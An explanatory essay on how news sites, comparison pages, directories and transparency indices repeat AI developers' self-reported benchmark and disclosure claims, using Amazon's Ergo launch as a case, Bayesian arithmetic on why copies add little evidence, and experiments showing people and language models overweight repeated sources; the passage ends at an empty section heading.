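# How independent documentation of AI models repeats developers' own claims

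## Who documents AI models and where the information comes from

Independent documentation of an AI model is material that people other than its developer publish about what the model can do, what it costs, how safe it is and how it was built. Buyers use it to choose between products, researchers to follow the field, and governments to decide which models need attention. Much of it starts from what the developer has already published.

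When a company releases a model, it usually publishes an announcement and a model card, a longer technical document that describes the model, its tests and its limits. Some companies publish a system card instead, which generally includes more about safety testing, though the two names overlap in practice. Most of the contents of these cards are self-reports, meaning statements or test results about a model from its own developer.

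Many of the test results are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. A score depends on both the model and the evaluation setup, which includes the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the compute and the scoring software. Changing the setup can shift a score by more than the differences between models that people argue about. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives an example from 2024. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, after prompting it to reason step by step. GPT-4o scored 87.2% with the method OpenAI had used for the other models in the comparison. That 1.5-point difference is larger than the 0.4 points by which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had led OpenAI's GPT-4 in an earlier launch comparison on the same benchmark.

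Outside documents come in several kinds. Transparency and safety indices score developers on what they disclose or how they manage risk. Registries, which are often official, list the same few facts about each model. Score databases collect benchmark results, and comparison sites compare models on price, speed and scores. Both are aggregators if they take results from other sources, even if they also run their own tests. News reports mostly appear within a day or two of a release. Commissioned assessments are studies that an outside tester carries out by arrangement with the developer, paid or unpaid.

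### Who ran the test and who published the number

In a first-party evaluation, the model's developer runs the test, and in a third-party evaluation, someone else does. The terms describe who ran the test, which is often not who published the result. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic printed METR's summary in its own system card. Someone who reads the summary there could mistake it for a self-report, although METR did the testing. METR discloses at the top of its own page that Anthropic had the opportunity to edit the text before METR signed off on it, but someone who reads only a quotation from the summary could miss this.

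A claim's provenance is the record of who produced it, how they produced it, and who has repeated it since. Claim laundering is the loss of attribution as people repeat a claim, so that a self-report reads as an independent finding. The term does not imply intent, since a headline writer who is short of space can drop the attribution by accident.

Sometimes a developer tests a rival's model. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a model with open weights, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. In the announcement, Amazon (2026) gave results for thirteen models on AI SWE, its own coding test. Ergo scored 65.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Ergo's score is a first-party result, while Opus's is a third-party result because Anthropic did not run the test. But Amazon competes with Anthropic and has little reason to look for the prompts that suit Opus best. Amazon also sells access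 to Opus through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, so its interests are mixed. The AI SWE result is hard to dismiss as marketing, since Amazon's own model lost by about twenty points. Ergo's narrow wins deserve more suspicion, such as its 74.2 against 71.3 for Opus on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark that Amazon ran on both models.

Developers can also copy a rival's published scores into their own comparison tables. Chan found that when Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, it took the original GPT-4's scores from OpenAI's March 2023 release post, although newer versions called GPT-4 Turbo had since come out. Microsoft researchers had published higher scores, and Chan worked out from their source code that they had used GPT-4 Turbo. On those scores, GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks that covered both models. Anthropic had copied OpenAI's figures accurately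 and had mentioned the higher ones in a footnote.

A single table can mix a developer's own measurements with those of outsiders. Amazon puts a dagger beside every result from an independently run public leaderboard and leaves its own runs unmarked. The daggered results include every score on AutomationBench-AA, one of nine tests in the main index of Artificial Analysis, a comparison site that runs its own evaluations.

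### Copying, grading, checking and measuring

The easiest thing someone outside Amazon can do with the claim that Ergo scores 65.4 on AI SWE is to copy it. Copying lets more readers see the figure and compare it with others, and a dated copy preserves what Amazon said in case it later edits its page. But the person copying the figure has not observed Ergo's performance, so the copy adds almost no evidence that the figure is right.

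A second option is to grade the disclosure by checking whether Amazon described the tasks, the number of attempts and the prompts. This provides new information, but only about Amazon's openness, so a developer could get a perfect score for fully describing a badly designed test.

An auditor could instead check the claim against records, for example by counting the passes in Amazon's logs and confirming that the model in the logs is the one Amazon released. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration included this kind of work in its recommendations for AI audits, which cover whether a system's processes, controls and performance are "as claimed". Such a check would expose a false or careless report, but it could easily miss a flaw in the test itself. If the tasks had leaked into Ergo's training data, for example, the logs would still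 show 65.4.

Readers can check some claims without special access. In *Ergo*, the software directory TrustList lists the model at 1.1 trillion parameters and its full 16-bit download at 2.22 terabytes. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, 1.1 trillion parameters take up 2.2 terabytes, so the parameter count is consistent with the download size.

The last option is to run a new test, which is the only one that produces a new observation of the model. Amazon labels AI SWE internal, so outsiders cannot repeat that test unless Amazon shares the tasks, but they can run related ones. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien gave Ergo and Opus 5.5 the same podcast transcript, using a program that turns transcripts into summaries with verified links. Both models took about 3.7 minutes. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35 and returned 20 verified links, while Opus cost $1.04 and returned 32. One job,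 run once per model, is a tiny sample, but apart from the list prices, the evidence did not come from Amazon. Larger new tests provide stronger evidence, though they can share errors with the developer's test if, for example, both use the same leaked questions.

### One figure from Amazon to a comparison site

Amazon reports in its announcement that Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task on AI SWE, against 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weights model. It says that the tasks come from its own businesses and that it kept their data out of training. The score it reports is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt.

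A day later, the figure appeared in The Rundown AI's news report *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The editors credited it to Amazon and linked to the announcement. They added the pass rates of Ergo and Opus 5.5 and a statement from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, that Ergo had worked about 3.5 times as fast as Opus at a tenth of the cost. (In Bien's one job, Ergo was no faster, and the cost was three to five times lower.) They left out the name of the test, the scoring rule and the fact that the tasks were in-house.

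The same two numbers then appear on AlternativeTo, a site where people look for substitutes for software they use. *Amazon launches Ergo* (Paul, 2026), a news item there, again credits Amazon and restores the name of the test.

| Detail | Amazon | The Rundown AI | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon ran the test | yes | yes | yes |
| Name of the test | AI SWE | missing | AI SWE |
| Scoring rule (pass@1) | yes | missing | missing |
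| Tasks from Amazon's own businesses | yes | missing | missing |
| Ergo's pass rate | 65.4 | 65.4% | missing |
| Model compared on speed and cost | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Date of publication | 1 December | 2 December | December |

The missing pass rate matters most to a buyer, who cannot work out the cost per solved task without it. If the $1.41 average cost per task includes failed attempts, Ergo costs about $2.16 per solved task and Kimi about $2.70, so the saving is closer to 20% than the 10% Amazon advertises. Readers also cannot tell from the three publication dates when Amazon ran the test.

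The claim remained attributed throughout, which makes this a mild case. Paul also wrote, incorrectly, that Ergo's 86.2 on another benchmark, GDPval-AA, was the best score among open-weights models. In Amazon's table it is sixth of eight, and Kimi leads with 89.0.

Other writers said less about where their claims came from. 杨 (2026) stated Amazon's comparison as fact in the headline of an article for the Chinese site DoNews, *亚马逊发布开放权重 AI 模型 Ergo，比 Kimi K3.1 Pro 更快更便宜* ("faster and cheaper than Kimi K3.1 Pro"), and credited it to Amazon only in the body. There, 杨 also translated, without attribution, Amazon's sentence that Ergo does well on common benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench Science. On that benchmark, Ergo scored 21.3, Kimi 35.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 67.9. This is a small case of claim laundering, which readers can spot immediately by comparing the article with Amazon's announcement.

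The day after the release, the engineer Aleksei Aleinikov (2026) published a comparison page, *Amazon Ergo vs. Claude Opus 5.5*. Aleinikov promised "real" benchmark numbers and opened with a list of them, but left out Amazon's daggers. The list shows Opus at 65.2% and Ergo at 46.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Amazon ran Ergo itself and took the Opus score from an outside leaderboard, so different setups could explain part of the 19-point gap.

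Reporters can avoid the problem by leaving the scores out. Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*, reported AWS's statement that Ergo was competitive on coding benchmarks and noted that AWS had given no details. TrustList avoids the problem by attributing the coding rankings to Amazon and explaining that they come from Amazon's own runs and that the directory does not store them as scores. A few pages about one release cannot show how common either practice is.

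### Why outsiders rely on developers

Running new tests on a model costs much more than copying a published score, which is almost free. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a coding benchmark of only ten tasks. To compare eight combinations of model and supporting software, the company scored 640 runs, an average of eight per task for each combination. It also had to license private code from other businesses. If each run cost what Ergo averaged on AI SWE, the model fees would total about $900. At ten times that price, which is roughly what AWS's comparison implies for Opus 5.5, they would total about $9,000. The tasks differ, so these are rough estimates, but the expense would recur with every new model and benchmark.

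Copying developers' claims is also faster than testing them. Two days after Ergo's release, the comparison site ModelIndex.ai listed prices from nine providers on its page *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026), but the columns for response time and output speed were still blank for Bedrock and several others. Public testing arenas, which rank models against one another, had no scores for Ergo on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Ergo Enters Three AI Testing Arenas With 1.1 Trillion Parameters* (2026). A score arrived within three days, placing Ergo fourth among open models and 32nd overall on an index of agent tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). By then, the first news reports and comparison pages were already out.

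An outside tester can have results ready on release day, but usually only with the developer's help. Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (2026) gave a score for a new NVIDIA model when NVIDIA announced it, and the site said it had "partnered with NVIDIA" on the evaluation. Amazon's launch table included leaderboard results for Ergo, so an outside tester presumably had the model before the public did.

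Money and time would not be enough, because only the developer knows some facts. Outsiders can inspect Ergo's size and design because its weights are open, but they depend on Anthropic for that information about a closed model such as Opus 5.5. How a company trained its model is harder to see from outside in both cases. Paul relays Amazon's estimate that Ergo's base model is 19.6 times as efficient on code as that of Kimi K2, an earlier Chinese model. That comparison depends on Amazon's own account of its training.

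NTIA cited this privileged access as a reason to value self-assessment, and judged in 2024 that companies' internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones. It also warned that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would, and concluded that self-assessment alone was unlikely to be enough. The AI SWE score, for example, measures skill on unfamiliar work only if Amazon kept the tasks out of Ergo's training data. Downloading the weights does not show whether it did, and the training records belong to Amazon.

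## Why repeating a claim adds little evidence, and why readers miss this

A buyer who looks up a new model may find the same benchmark score in the developer's announcement, a news report, a comparison page and a software directory, even though only one test took place. Probability theory shows fairly precisely how much the three extra pages should change the buyer's mind. Experiments suggest that many readers change their minds a good deal more than they should.

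### One report and three copies

The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which describes how new evidence should change a degree of belief. It is simplest in terms of odds. A 75% belief corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, because the claim is three times as likely to be true as false. The rule is then a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change your confidence in the claim.

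Suppose the buyer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do some kind of work, or odds of 1 to 1. The developer then reports a high score. If the model can do the work, the probability that the developer would have a high score to report is, say, 0.9. If it can't, the probability is, say, 0.3, because the developer might still get a high score through luck, a generous evaluation setup or a habit of publishing only the best results. All the numbers in this example are invented. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 1 and the buyer's belief rises to 75%.

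Three websites then copy the score. They would have copied it whether or not the model was capable, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the buyer should stay at 75%. A buyer who mistakes the copies for separate findings will instead multiply the odds by 3 four times, which gives odds of 81 to 1 and a belief of 98.8%. That buyer puts the chance that the model is not capable at 1.2%, when the evidence supports 25%.

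For a reader who has not seen the developer's announcement, the first copy they find is almost as strong evidence as the announcement itself, and later copies add nothing. The first copy is slightly weaker because copying can introduce errors, such as the wrong ranking for Ergo on AlternativeTo.

Suppose an outside laboratory runs its own test. Its staff have less reason to overstate the model's ability, so the re-run gives a high score with probability 0.9 if the model is capable and 0.1 if it is not. If the laboratory's errors are independent of the developer's, a high score multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 9, to 27 to 1, and raises belief to 96.4%. A low score would have cut the odds to 1 to 3 and belief to 25%, whereas a faithful copy of a high score is always high. Two independent re-runs with low scores would bring belief below 4%, even if many pages still repeated the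 high score.

### When two tests share an error

The 96.4% figure assumes that the two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons, but they might share a cause. Suppose that for one in five incapable models, the test questions leaked into the training data, and that a leak always produces a high score on both tests. For the rest, the developer's report is high with probability 0.125 and the re-run is high with probability 0.1, independently.

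Taken alone, the developer's report is as informative as before, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But an incapable model now gets two high scores with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.21, up from 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. A capable model gets two high scores with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The likelihood ratio for the pair is therefore 0.81/0.21, or about 3.9, which puts the probability that the model is capable at about 79%.

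So the re-run adds only about four percentage points, compared with 21 when the errors were unrelated, even though the laboratory did nothing wrong. When an incapable model has a high reported score, a leak is the cause two times out of three (0.2 out of 0.3), and the same leak guarantees that the re-run will also produce a high score.

In this example, a third high score from another re-run on the same questions would lower belief slightly, from 79% to about 78%, because a capable model gets a high score nine times in ten, while a leaked test always produces one. A high score on newly written questions would raise belief to about 97%, if the leak could not affect them and the new test was otherwise as good as the first re-run.

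### How many sources a group is worth

Most real cases fall somewhere between a verbatim copy and a wholly unrelated test. One way to handle them is to ask how many independent sources a group of related ones is worth. Suppose n tests each estimate a model's true score, with errors of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two tests have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. The effective number of sources is then

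n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) credits this result, for normally distributed errors, to a 1985 paper by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler. The result follows from the variance of an average. If each error has variance σ², the average of m unrelated errors has variance σ²/m, and the average of n errors with correlation r has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

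If four tests are each typically off by 4 points and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically off by 2 points. If half the variance of each error instead comes from a flaw that all four tests share, the correlation between their errors is r = 0.5. The four tests are then equivalent to 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent tests, and their average is typically off by about 3.2 points. Adding six more tests of the same kind raises the effective number only to 1.8 and lowers the typical error only to 3.0 points. Any number of such tests is equivalent to at most 1/r, or two, independent tests.

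The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no reports. Shao and colleagues calculated exact values for three agreeing reports from one source, each correct 65% of the time. If the correlation between the reports is 0.3, the second is worth 0.53 of an independent report and the third is worth 0.18. Together, the three are worth 1.7 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.9. At a correlation of 0.6, the exact calculation gives about 1.3.

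The larger problem is that readers rarely know r. They can sometimes estimate it roughly: a directory that copies the developer's score has r = 1, and two laboratories that use the same public questions with different prompts have an r between 0 and 1. But readers can easily guess too low. Some testers use AI models to grade other models' answers, and adding more AI judges looks like adding independent opinions. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models agree when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They found that models' errors are correlated, more strongly when the models share a developer or base architecture, and when they are individually more accurate. Their measure is not the r in the formula, but if three judges' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the panel would provide only as much evidence as one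 and a half independent judges.

### Whether followers ever add weight

Philosophers have argued over the same problem in choosing which experts to trust. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman argued that a layperson faced with two experts who disagree should not simply side with the one whom more of the other experts support. The others might be like the followers of a guru, who believe whatever the guru believes. A listener who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more about the question by hearing theirs. A rule that gives weight to every reliable person would still count each follower, because they hold the same beliefs as the guru and so are exactly as reliable.

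Goldman backed this up with Bayes' rule. Let X be the guru, Y a follower and H the claim. The likelihood ratio for learning that both believe H is the product of two fractions:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)]

The left-hand fraction is the weight of the guru's opinion alone. For a blind follower, both probabilities in the right-hand fraction are 1, so that fraction equals 1 and multiplying by it changes nothing.

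A follower who adopts only 80% or 40% of the guru's beliefs also adds no evidence if the percentage is the same for true and false beliefs. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A website that reprints four in ten press releases, depending on how much space it has that day, fits the description because its choices, though they look selective, don't depend on which claims are true.

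A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to share the first person's belief when it is true than when it is false. Goldman described two ways this could happen. The second person could reach the belief independently, as a second eyewitness or a separate experimenter does. Or they could listen to the first person's reasons, consider objections the first person had missed, and agree only after finding that the objections fail.

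David Coady replied in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general. Coady held that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing. Coady also thought that the principle's failure matters for rumours as well as for experts. In 2013, Jennifer Lackey raised the related difficulty that it is hard to say precisely what kind of dependence makes an extra believer worthless as evidence. A person can take a belief from someone else and still have judged that source's reliability and stayed alert for reasons to doubt it.

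The two replies are good reasons not to dismiss every second-hand opinion, but they are much weaker reasons to trust a site that copies press releases. The cancellation in Goldman's formula follows arithmetically whenever the repeater is as likely to pass on a false claim as a true one. How often real repeaters are like that, and how much the listener already knows, are open questions. Suppose a directory lists scores only from developers whose earlier claims held up in re-runs. A buyer who knows nothing about a developer learns from the listing that it has a good record and should trust the score somewhat more, while a buyer who had already looked up the record learns nothing new.

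A repeater can also add evidence by rejecting claims that look doubtful. If a site's editors print a developer's high score with probability 0.9 when the model is capable and 0.6 when it is not, seeing the score in print multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1.5. The buyer's belief would rise from 75% to about 82%. The editors reject 40% of the false claims and only 10% of the true ones, but their filtering adds much less evidence than the independent re-run did. Three such sites would raise belief to 91% if their editors judged separately, but only to 82% if all three relied on the same reviewer's opinion.

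Readers also have trouble telling which sites filter claims, because they see what a site published but rarely what it rejected. A single page from a carefully edited site can look the same as one from a careless site.

### Experiments with numbers

The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested whether people correct for repeated information in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants in a laboratory estimated quantities, such as the number of items in an imaginary container, and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced a noisy estimate of the true value. Participants saw A's estimate directly and heard about the other three through intermediaries.

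In the uncorrelated group, each intermediary passed on one computer's number. In the correlated group, each reported the average of that number and computer A's. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who understood the arrangement could recover B's number by doubling the average of A's and B's numbers and subtracting A's. The best estimate for either group was the average of the four original numbers. But a participant in the correlated group who averaged the four figures on the screen would give A's number a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%.

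One round from a follow-up version shows how much this can distort people's answers. The four original numbers were 810, −822, −99 and 409, which average 74.5. The correlated group saw 810, −6, 355.5 and 609.5, which average 442.25. The median answer was 75 in the uncorrelated group and 208.5 in the correlated one.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant on a scale where 0 means full correction for the repetition and 1 means none. In the main experiment, with 47 people per group, the median was 0.68 in the correlated group and 0.05 in the uncorrelated one. The mistake cost people money, with the correlated group earning €10.25 on average and the uncorrelated group €12.92. Tripling the stakes for two new groups of 47 barely changed the medians (0.65 and 0.02). Participants also did not improve over the ten rounds. In a market version with 144 people per group, the medians were 0.69 and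 0.04.

Participants varied a lot around these medians. The economists fitted a statistical model with two types of people to the correlated groups. In that model, about 17% of participants corrected almost perfectly, while the other 83% had an average score of 0.79. Adding a third type split the larger group and improved the fit a little.

The bias also depends heavily on the task. In a simpler version, its median was about zero in both groups, although individual answers still varied widely. Most people had the arithmetic skills to get the main task right too, but they approached it the wrong way. Enke and Zimmermann found that directing their attention to the correlation and the original numbers had large effects. This is fairly encouraging for publishers of model scores, since it suggests that readers could make use of a clear note on where a number came from. But participants could reconstruct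 every original number, which readers of a comparison site often cannot do, even if they think to try.

### Experiments with articles

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) tested whether the same thing happens when people read prose rather than average numbers. The 240 participants, US adults recruited online, read invented news articles about Japan's economy. A third read four articles predicting growth, each citing a different expert, and one predicting the opposite. Another third read the same mix, except that all four positive articles cited the same expert. The rest read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

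A reader who counted only original sources would have treated the second and third situations alike, since both had one expert per side. In fact, four articles with a shared expert were almost as persuasive as four with separate experts. Two further experiments, each with 240 new participants, had similar results:

| Experiment | Four separate sources compared with one article | Four articles sharing a source compared with one article | Separate sources compared with a shared source |
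|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | +15 points (d = 0.74) | +13 points (d = 0.61) | +2 points (d = 0.12) |
| Student essays | +12 points (d = 0.55) | +11 points (d = 0.50) | +1 point (d = 0.06) |
| News articles, with a question about sources before the rating | +14 points (d = 0.61) | +11 points (d = 0.51) | +3 points (d = 0.17) |

Here d is the difference divided by the spread of people's answers, and by convention 0.5 counts as a medium-sized effect. None of the differences in the last column was statistically significant.

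If four journalists all choose the same expert, perhaps they checked and found that expert unusually good, which would make them useful filters, like the selective editors above. To rule this out, Yousif and colleagues switched to essays about a proposed tax policy in Sweden, written by students who could not have verified anything. They also matched the facts across conditions, so that readers of four essays learned the same facts as readers of one. The effect was almost as large as before.

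Participants had noticed the shared source. In all three experiments they identified the cited sources at well above chance, and in the third they did so just before giving their rating. According to the paper's summary, the illusion appeared even right after participants had said that agreement among independent sources was more believable. Many people seem to know that independence matters but don't apply this when they judge a claim.

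Readers may still discount claims slightly when the sources are shared. With 80 people per group, each comparison in the last column has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The average discount across the three comparisons is roughly 2 points, with a margin of about 3.5, so a discount of 5 points would fit the data. That is still much less than the 11 to 13 points that repetition added.

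The result also has more than one possible explanation. People who read four articles saw the argument four times, and repetition alone can make a statement seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Readers may also have doubted that four experts offering the same facts were independent. That doubt would make their response to the separate experts too weak, or at least cautious, but it would not explain why one expert became more convincing when four articles cited that person.

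A final experiment by Yousif and colleagues found a limit to the illusion. Participants discounted repeated accounts from a single source when the claim concerned something a person could see directly, such as an event with witnesses. Perhaps people find it obvious that three friends who heard about an accident from one witness are not witnesses themselves. The same kind of repetition is less obvious with an economic forecast, and a benchmark score is arguably closer to the forecast.

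A later study, *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, used mock social-media posts and had each of 78 US adults judge 60 real-world claims. The posts showed people disagreeing, agreeing independently or agreeing on the basis of shared sources. Almost all participants moved towards the consensus, so the overall effect probably does not come from a few very suggestible people, though the sample is too small to say much about the wider population.

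### Language models as readers

A buyer may also ask a language model to summarise the pages, in which case the model weighs the evidence. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, with each version attributed to an invented source. Most of the models favoured versions attributed to government agencies and newspapers over those attributed to individuals and social-media accounts.

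The researchers then showed the social-media version twice, attributed to the same account both times. All 13 models switched to it, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. Showing it in two separate tables from two different accounts raised the shift only slightly, to 34 points. But when a single table named both accounts as its source, the shift was only 6 points and the models stayed with the government's version. Repeating the text affected the answers much more than adding sources did.

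Telling the models that simple repetition should not influence their choice helped, but usually did not fully restore their original preference. Extra training worked better. For one small model, training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by 78% when a government agency and a social-media account disagreed. Schuster and colleagues made the models answer immediately, without reasoning step by step, and all 13 models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the size of the effect may differ in stronger models or when models reason first.

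Most pages about a new model reword the developer's claims, which is a harder problem than verbatim repetition. Medicine has a close parallel, because one clinical trial can lead to several papers. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a medical claim, a report from a trial that supported it, and then another report from either the same trial or a separate one. In one example, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines.

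When asked directly which of two further reports came from a separate trial, GPT-5.5 was right in all 30 attempts, ten for each of three medical topics. In a different task, the researchers asked it to weigh all the evidence for the claim, and it marked the second report from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15 attempts. Yet it handled exact repeats and empty updates correctly 45 times out of 45. It could recognise a copy, and could identify a shared origin when asked, but did not use that second ability when weighing the evidence. Yousif and colleagues saw something quite similar in people.

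Grouping the reports by trial and telling the models to combine evidence by trial reduced GPT-5.5's error from four attempts in five to none on each of two further topics, and it still counted the independent trials. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, still made the error every time. Krishna and colleagues covered only five topics in these direct tests of origin, and repeated attempts on one topic mostly show that a model is consistent, so the results do not show how common the error is.

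Newer models can do the arithmetic very well when the prompt states how the sources are related. Shao and colleagues built 2,976 artificial cases in which two sources each issued three reports. The prompt gave the reliability of the reports and how strongly those from one source depended on each other, so each case had an exact answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within a tenth of a percentage point of it in nearly every case. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. When a source's three reports were pure copies, it weighted them as about 2.9 independent reports. With that weighting, three copies of a report that is right 65% of the time would raise belief from 50% to about 86%, but the correct figure is 65%.

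A common remedy is to instruct the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues found that this helped Haiku when the reports were copies. But when the three reports were independent despite their shared label, Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction and became much less accurate, with a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Ignoring every report after the first discards useful evidence if the later reports are new tests, so how well the instruction works depends on knowing which reports are copies.

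Models may rely on the text itself to tell where evidence came from. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that most models they tested were sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources. They also found that a claimed origin changed how much weight a model gave to evidence, even when nothing in the conversation confirmed that origin. Anyone who controls the text can therefore give a claim more weight by attributing it to a more trusted source.

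## Indices and registries built from developers' disclosures

Universities and nonprofits publish transparency and safety indices, but the information in them comes largely from developers, and very few of the researchers test models themselves. Some researchers search for what companies have already published, while others ask companies to fill in a form, and that choice alone can change a score by many points.

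### Three editions of a transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main model. Each of its 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company discloses how much compute it used in training. The project began with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), whose stated aims were to measure how much developers shared and to encourage them to share more.

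For that first edition, the researchers searched the internet for public information about ten companies and let the companies contest their draft scores. The average score was 37. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to submit reports instead, and 14 of the 19 they contacted did so. The researchers wanted to avoid overlooking information, get clearer statements and spare themselves an open-ended search. The average score rose to 58.

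Much of that rise came from the change in method. Companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If every such disclosure earned a point, the average without them would have been about 41, four points above the 2023 figure. Readers could see more than before, but the scores are weak evidence that companies had become more open of their own accord.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, but only seven submitted reports. The researchers wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. They also rewrote most of the indicators.

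| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathered the information | researchers | companies | seven companies, and researchers for six more |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators unchanged from the previous edition | first edition | 100 | 9 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

Some questions were harder in 2025, so the fall from 58 to 41 does not by itself show that companies became more secretive. In 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the ones it had specifically trained for. Comparisons on a single question are better evidence. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but withheld it in 2025.

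Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged about 54, and the other six averaged about 25. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. Companies can supply facts that no outsider could find, and companies that decline to write a report may be more secretive anyway. To separate the two, the researchers looked at six indicators that depend on inherently public material, such as terms of use or downloadable weights, where writing the report should give a company little advantage. The report writers averaged 4.6 points out of six and the others 3.5, a much smaller relative gap than in the full scores, so both explanations are probably partly right.

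Three companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) account for much of the lead held by companies that wrote their own reports. Without them, that group averages 36.5. Anthropic, whose report the researchers wrote, scored 46, higher than Google, Amazon, OpenAI or Meta. However, Anthropic engaged at length with the draft. At that stage, companies clarified or updated their answers on about 19 indicators each, and scores rose by nearly ten points on average. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much staff time it spends on the index. Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre that publishes the reports, lists who prepared each one, so readers can at least see whether two scores were produced in the same way.

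Searches also miss relevant information. Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside their own search for the six companies without reports. On average, the agent found more relevant information than the researchers on 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found more on eight. A company may therefore sometimes have missed a point in the 2023 edition, which relied on searching by people, only because nobody found the right page.

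### What a disclosure point stands for

IBM and Writer were the only companies in the 2025 edition to disclose what their main models had cost to build. IBM reported a total of $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Two researchers independently judged whether each disclosure met the criterion, and IBM got the point, as it would have if the true cost had been $20 million.

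The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgements in that edition. This suggests that the criteria are fairly clear, but it doesn't show whether the disclosures are accurate. In the published method, the researchers discuss disagreements, and the company responds to its draft scores and then validates the final report. The method doesn't include checking disclosures against records or a test.

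Since 2025 the researchers have also awarded a point when a company says it does not have the information and names the party that does, such as a cloud provider that knows how much energy a training run used. Writer received every point for usage data, yet Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. Writer and IBM had explained that they lack key information from the businesses that deploy their models. The rule is reasonable because regulators learn whom to ask, but a reader who sees only Writer's 100% could easily assume that the company had disclosed detailed usage statistics.

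The index is most useful for showing which self-reports outsiders could check. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the tests. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects leaked questions, even if someone else repeats the test and gets the same result. The researchers add information of their own here, since companies do not advertise that their results are hard to reproduce.

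Outsiders can check a few disclosures by arithmetic. Meta reported that training Llama 4 took 7.38 million hours on chips that draw up to 700 watts, and emitted 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. At full power, the chips would have used about 5.2 gigawatt-hours, so the reported emissions equal roughly 390 grams per kilowatt-hour, a normal figure for US electricity. The figures are consistent, perhaps because Meta calculated one from the other, so this check could catch an arithmetic error but not a wrong count of hours.

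### Safety grades and the companies that answer

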